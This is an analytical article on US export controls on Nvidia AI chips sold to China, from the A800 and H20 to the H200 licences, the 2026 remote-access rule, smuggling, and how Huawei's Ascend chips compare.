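Chinese companies can also get AI computing power by buying finished American chips. The US government has never banned all such sales. It sets performance limits, and Nvidia has designed several chips for China that stay just below them. In January 2026 the US government opened the way for sales of the H200, a chip far above those limits. The Chinese government let only a small number into the country, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 there.

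### The limits of October 2022 and the A800

The first rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once. One was a score of 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP. The other was a speed of 600 GB/s for exchanging data with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 was slightly above the first limit and exactly at the second:

312 × 16 = 4,992, with links of 600 GB/s

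Nvidia slowed the A100's chip-to-chip links to 400 GB/s and sold that version in China as the A800. It also cut the H100's links from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s and called that version the H800. Both chips kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals. Slower links hamper training but matter less in serving models. Huawei's CloudMatrix paper compiles published tests in which DeepSeek's H800s generated answers about as fast as H100s did.

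BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. It reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. But for about a year, Chinese companies needed no licence to buy chips that matched the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best.

### The limits of October 2023 and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped link speed from the test. As CSET points out, this was the limit around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. A TPP of 4,800 now brought a chip under control whatever its links, which caught both the A800 and the H800. BIS also introduced performance density, with a strict limit of 5.92 and a lower tier of controlled chips beneath it. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower tier covers two groups:

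- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, just misses both groups. It performs 296 trillion operations per second in FP8 and has the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic switched off:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

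If Nvidia had run the H20 2 per cent faster, its TPP would have passed 2,400. To keep the performance density below 3.2 at the chip's TPP of 2,368, Nvidia had to make the die larger than 740 mm² (2,368 / 3.2). It therefore had to use almost as much silicon as in an H100 for 15 per cent of the computing power.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Sold in China without a licence |
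|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2022–23 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19 | 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 2024–25 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19 | never |

The new rule put no limit on links or memory. Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s link speed as the H100 and more memory bandwidth, at 4.0 TB/s compared with 3.35 TB/s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that its controls could help Chinese suppliers. One commenter told it that the 2022 rule had given Chinese materials companies a significant boost. BIS replied that Chinese firms might try to fill the gaps, and that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China needs but doesn't make. Whether a chip fits that description is a useful test for each one Nvidia has sold to China since.

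### The licence requirement and revenue share of 2025

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for H20 exports to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Nvidia's chips disappeared from the Chinese market for a time, according to the Chinese business news report *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (Caixin, 2026), which describes the requirement as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute. BIS imposed the requirement by informing Nvidia directly, without changing its published thresholds. The requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, which the thresholds did not cover.

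The US government reversed its position that summer. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for export licences. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By then, however, Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible security weaknesses in the H20, which the company denied, and they discouraged firms from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in its August to October quarter.

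### The H200 rule of January 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and computes as fast, so its TPP is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) kept that threshold but changed BIS's review of applications to case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s.

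The rule names two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion FP8 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,920, so the ceiling appears to follow the MI325X more closely than the H200. Nvidia's B300 is far above the ceiling, with a TPP of 54,000 and memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other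 places, including Russia and Iran.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped H200s directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, BIS would still presume denial. The chips therefore travel first to the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent import tariff. Taxing the chips as imports also avoids the constitutional objection to the H20 deal. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the arrangement infuriated those in Washington who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power.

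### What each chip adds to an Ascend 950

The table compares the two Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. As in the earlier comparison, the times are for a 70-billion-parameter model stored in FP8 and serving one user, with each chip running at its theoretical peak.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Prompt of 2,000 tokens (ms) | Each token of the answer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
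| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 946 | 17.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 280 | 17.5 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 141 | 14.6 |

The H20 already had less computing power than Chinese chips when Washington restricted it. The Ascend 910C had more than five times its total processing performance (TPP). The H20 offered memory bandwidth for decode, and it came with 96 GB of HBM, which China could hardly make. By BIS's own test, the H20's memory was the gateway item, not its computing power.

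The H200 has about twice the TPP of the Ascend 950, so 100,000 H200s add as much FP8 arithmetic as 198,000 Ascend 950s. Those H200s also carry 14.1 million GB of HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM in 2026 implies about 23 million GB of Chinese HBM, if each chip has 96 GB.

The H200's advantage over Huawei's 950 depends on the number format. The H200 has no FP4 circuits, while the 950 runs as fast in FP4 as the H200 does in FP8. A company serving a model compressed to 4 bits would therefore get about the same peak arithmetic from either chip. If Huawei ships the 960DT in early 2027 as planned, it will match the H200's TPP of 16,000 and have twice its bandwidth. The H200 would then mainly make up for Huawei's limited chip production and the state of its software.

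Price may not favour the H200 much either. Suppose one costs $25,000 and the buyer bears the whole tariff, for a total of $31,250. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for the 950DT,

H200: 1,979 TFLOPS / $31,250 = 0.063 TFLOPS per dollar

950DT: 1,000 TFLOPS / $20,000 = 0.050 TFLOPS per dollar

The H200 would offer about 27 per cent more FP8 arithmetic per dollar, but the 950DT would offer about 30 per cent more bandwidth per dollar. Both prices are guesses, and Huawei's chip probably reaches a smaller share of its peak speed in practice than Nvidia's does.

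### From approval to the end of shipments

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In mid-July, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said that deliveries had begun but in very limited numbers, Caixin reports.

Beijing was now the main obstacle to H200 sales. It restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Early in November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

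On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress took over after Jensen Huang resigned the week before. She said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume.

At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 H200s. That is consistent with ten approved companies and about 10,000 chips for some of them, but the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion. Perhaps Nvidia or a distributor still owned most of them and Nvidia hadn't recorded a sale, or the count was too high. The rule's cap is another way to check the count, since Nvidia could export 600,000 H200s to China only if it had shipped at least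 1.2 million to American customers.

| Quantity of H200s | Computing power (H100e) | Compared with Huawei's estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 96,000 (what $2.4 billion might buy) | 96,000 | 11% |
| 600,000 (reported stock in Hong Kong) | 600,000 | 68% |

Kress didn't explain the halt. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. But it had done the same the quarter before and then made $2.4 billion in such sales, so the statement about shipments is stronger evidence than the forecast. Caixin thinks Nvidia's new management is more cautious about China. The company has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, whose chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's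 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But even without political caution, Nvidia had little reason to send more chips if hundreds of thousands were waiting for Beijing's permission.

The loss is small for Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so the Chinese sales made up about 2 per cent.

### Rented computers abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time over the internet on computers in Malaysia or Singapore. An operator outside China may have Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, and a Chinese customer who rents those no longer faces a per-chip gap. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in China, but the estimate is based on customs data, so it probably leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

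BIS closed part of this route in 2023 by requiring a licence for exports to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It was worried that they would set up data centres abroad to train their models. Non-Chinese data centre owners could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

The rule that the US government issued on 16 November 2026 covers these rentals. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review the applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of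 12 million in one data centre or several linked ones. Dividing by the TPP of each chip shows how many an operator could provide without crossing it:

H200: 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757 chips

B300: 12,000,000 / 54,000 = 222 chips

Rubin: 12,000,000 / 140,000 = 85 chips

That is about three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks, or slightly more than one Rubin rack. It is enough to serve a model to many users but not to train a leading one quickly. At an MFU of 30 per cent in 16-bit arithmetic, 757 H200s would take about 16 months to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A Chinese company could rent chips below the threshold at several sites, but training one model across unlinked sites is very difficult.

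The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster adds that some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption covers much of the ordinary business of companies like ByteDance. It also makes enforcement harder, because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

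BIS now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips go to American-owned companies. It considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foundries in third countries, which is how Huawei had obtained its TSMC dies. At the same time, it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the government had never enforced.

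The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. This arrangement suggests that control over chip policy has shifted within the administration, and possibly that the January policy on the H200 has less support than it did.

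### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gets around both the US performance limits and Beijing's import restrictions. Smugglers have reason to choose the B300 over the H200, because it is worth more for the same risk. One B300 provides as much FP8 arithmetic as 4.5 Ascend 950s. If smugglers brought 100,000 B300s into China in a year, they would add about 227,000 H100e, a quarter of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

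The real number of Nvidia chips reaching China is unknown. US authorities first examined Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, in 2024 and are still investigating it. An American official says DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which no Chinese company can legally import. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of 2026, which is hard to explain because few H200s had arrived by July. Many may have been weaker cards that need no licence, such as workstation models, but some could have come through unofficial channels.

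The US government can cut off a rented cluster by pressuring its operator, who usually knows who the customers are. It can't cut off a smuggled chip once the chip is in China, but the chip's owner can't count on Nvidia for repairs or on a steady supply for a large cluster. Tighter rules on rental are likely to push some customers to smuggling, and vice versa.

### The argument for selling

Nvidia has long argued that American companies should compete for Chinese customers. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports. The argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing for CUDA, so Huawei's software won't get the users it needs to improve. Huawei will also have less money to invest in its next chip if those developers buy from Nvidia.

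The part about software has some support. Chinese laboratories have kept their hardest training runs on Nvidia's chips, and CANN has improved much more for serving models, where Ascends are in regular use, than for training them. DeepSeek's plan to train V5 on Ascends would probably be less attractive if it could buy as many H200s as it wanted. But developers are less tied to CUDA than before. DeepSeek now publishes code that runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so a laboratory can train on Nvidia's chips and serve its models on Ascends.

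The revenue argument holds only if Huawei loses sales to Nvidia, and in 2026 it was losing few. Huawei already had more demand than it could meet, so if a Chinese company bought an H200 instead of an Ascend, Huawei could sell the Ascend to another customer. Competition from Nvidia could still have lowered Ascend prices. At $20,000 each, a 20 per cent price cut on the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would cost Huawei about $1.3 billion.

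Huawei could use that money to develop chips, pay suppliers in advance or help them buy equipment. But money alone doesn't solve CXMT's and SMIC's technical problems, and a new production line takes years, so higher demand raises prices first, then investment, and finally output.

### The argument against selling

McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's shortage, arguing that if Huawei can't make enough chips, American sales mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Chinese chips. Estimates for 2026 support this. If all Chinese designers together supply an estimated 1.1 million H100e, the 96,000 H200s that may have been sold would raise the country's supply by 9 per cent, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would raise it by 55 per cent.

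Small quantities can also matter more than one would expect from these percentages, because customers can use the H200s for the work that Ascends do worst. At an MFU of 30 per cent in 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 H200s could pre-train V4-Pro in about 38 days. Beijing's restrictions thus left several internet companies with enough Nvidia chips to train a large model, while Chinese suppliers kept most of the demand for chips to serve models. This is a sensible way to ration imports for a government that wants both strong models and a domestic chip industry, whether or not Beijing planned it.

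The case against selling weakens if Chinese supply catches up with demand. Each H200 sold would then displace about two Ascend 950s in FP8 work, or one in FP4, and Nvidia's argument about revenue would apply. Supply is unlikely to catch up soon, given Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's output up to 2028.

Beijing also controls these sales, though both sides of the debate tend to treat the decision as Washington's. The United States licensed first the H20 and then the H200 in 2025 and 2026, and both times Beijing held back most of the sales. Chinese restrictions protect Huawei's market whether or not Washington allows exports, so a looser American policy might not have kept many developers on CUDA or added much to China's computing power. Beijing could still reverse course and release the chips in Hong Kong if Chinese companies fell far behind in AI. Those chips have presumably already passed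 American controls, because US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

### Chinese officials and experts

China's Commerce Ministry declared its "firm opposition" to the November rule and said the rule disrupted the global semiconductor supply chain, according to Tao and Chi (2026) in the Global Times article *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*. The ministry's position can be reconciled with Beijing's own limits on H200 imports if the government wants Chinese companies to be free to use foreign chips, especially in data centres abroad, but wants to decide how many enter the country.

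Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications expert quoted in the article, says that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware, but that many inference tasks, which involve running a trained model, "don't need high-end chips at all". He wants China to keep developing its own chips. He thinks Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington later relaxes its rules, because more software will run on Chinese hardware by then. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, expects Nvidia's new compliance committee to make the company safer politically but possibly less competitive.

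The Global Times is a state newspaper, so it isn't surprising that its experts favour domestic chips, but Xiang's division of labour matches what Chinese companies are doing. It also gives some support to both American arguments. Nvidia could permanently lose the market for serving models, and China would miss training chips the most.

### What would show that controls speed up or slow down substitution

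SMIC's output of good wafers and CXMT's output of usable HBM would be better evidence of whether controls on finished chips speed up substitution than Chinese chipmakers' market share, which rises whenever Nvidia leaves. If the controls do speed it up, both outputs should grow faster after a restriction than the companies had planned before it, and the increase should follow new orders or prepayments from customers who had lost access to Nvidia. If output stays on its earlier path while prices rise, the controls have mainly made computing power scarcer.

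On the software side, more models trained from start to finish on Ascends would be a sign of faster substitution, particularly if their developers stayed with Huawei when they could get Nvidia's chips again. A laboratory that goes back to Nvidia at the first opportunity, as DeepSeek did after its failed R2 run, has used Ascends only because it had nothing better.

The effects of the U.S. controls are difficult to separate, because those on finished chips give Huawei customers while those on chipmaking tools and memory keep it from supplying them. Chinese policy complicates the comparison, since Beijing restricted the H20 and H200 just as Washington was allowing them. Any count of China's computing power also has to include rented and smuggled chips. If a Chinese company rents a B300 in place of a banned H200, it loses no computing power and has no need to buy from Huawei.

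The end of H200 shipments in November 2026 should by itself have little effect on Huawei's output in 2027, because only about 100,000 chips had probably been sold in the previous quarter and the much larger stock in Hong Kong could still enter the mainland. The remote-access rule may have a larger effect. If Chinese companies lose access to rented clusters after 17 February and turn to Huawei's Ascend chips for training, Huawei will gain demanding users for its software, but it will have to divert chips from other customers to serve them until CXMT and SMIC can supply more.
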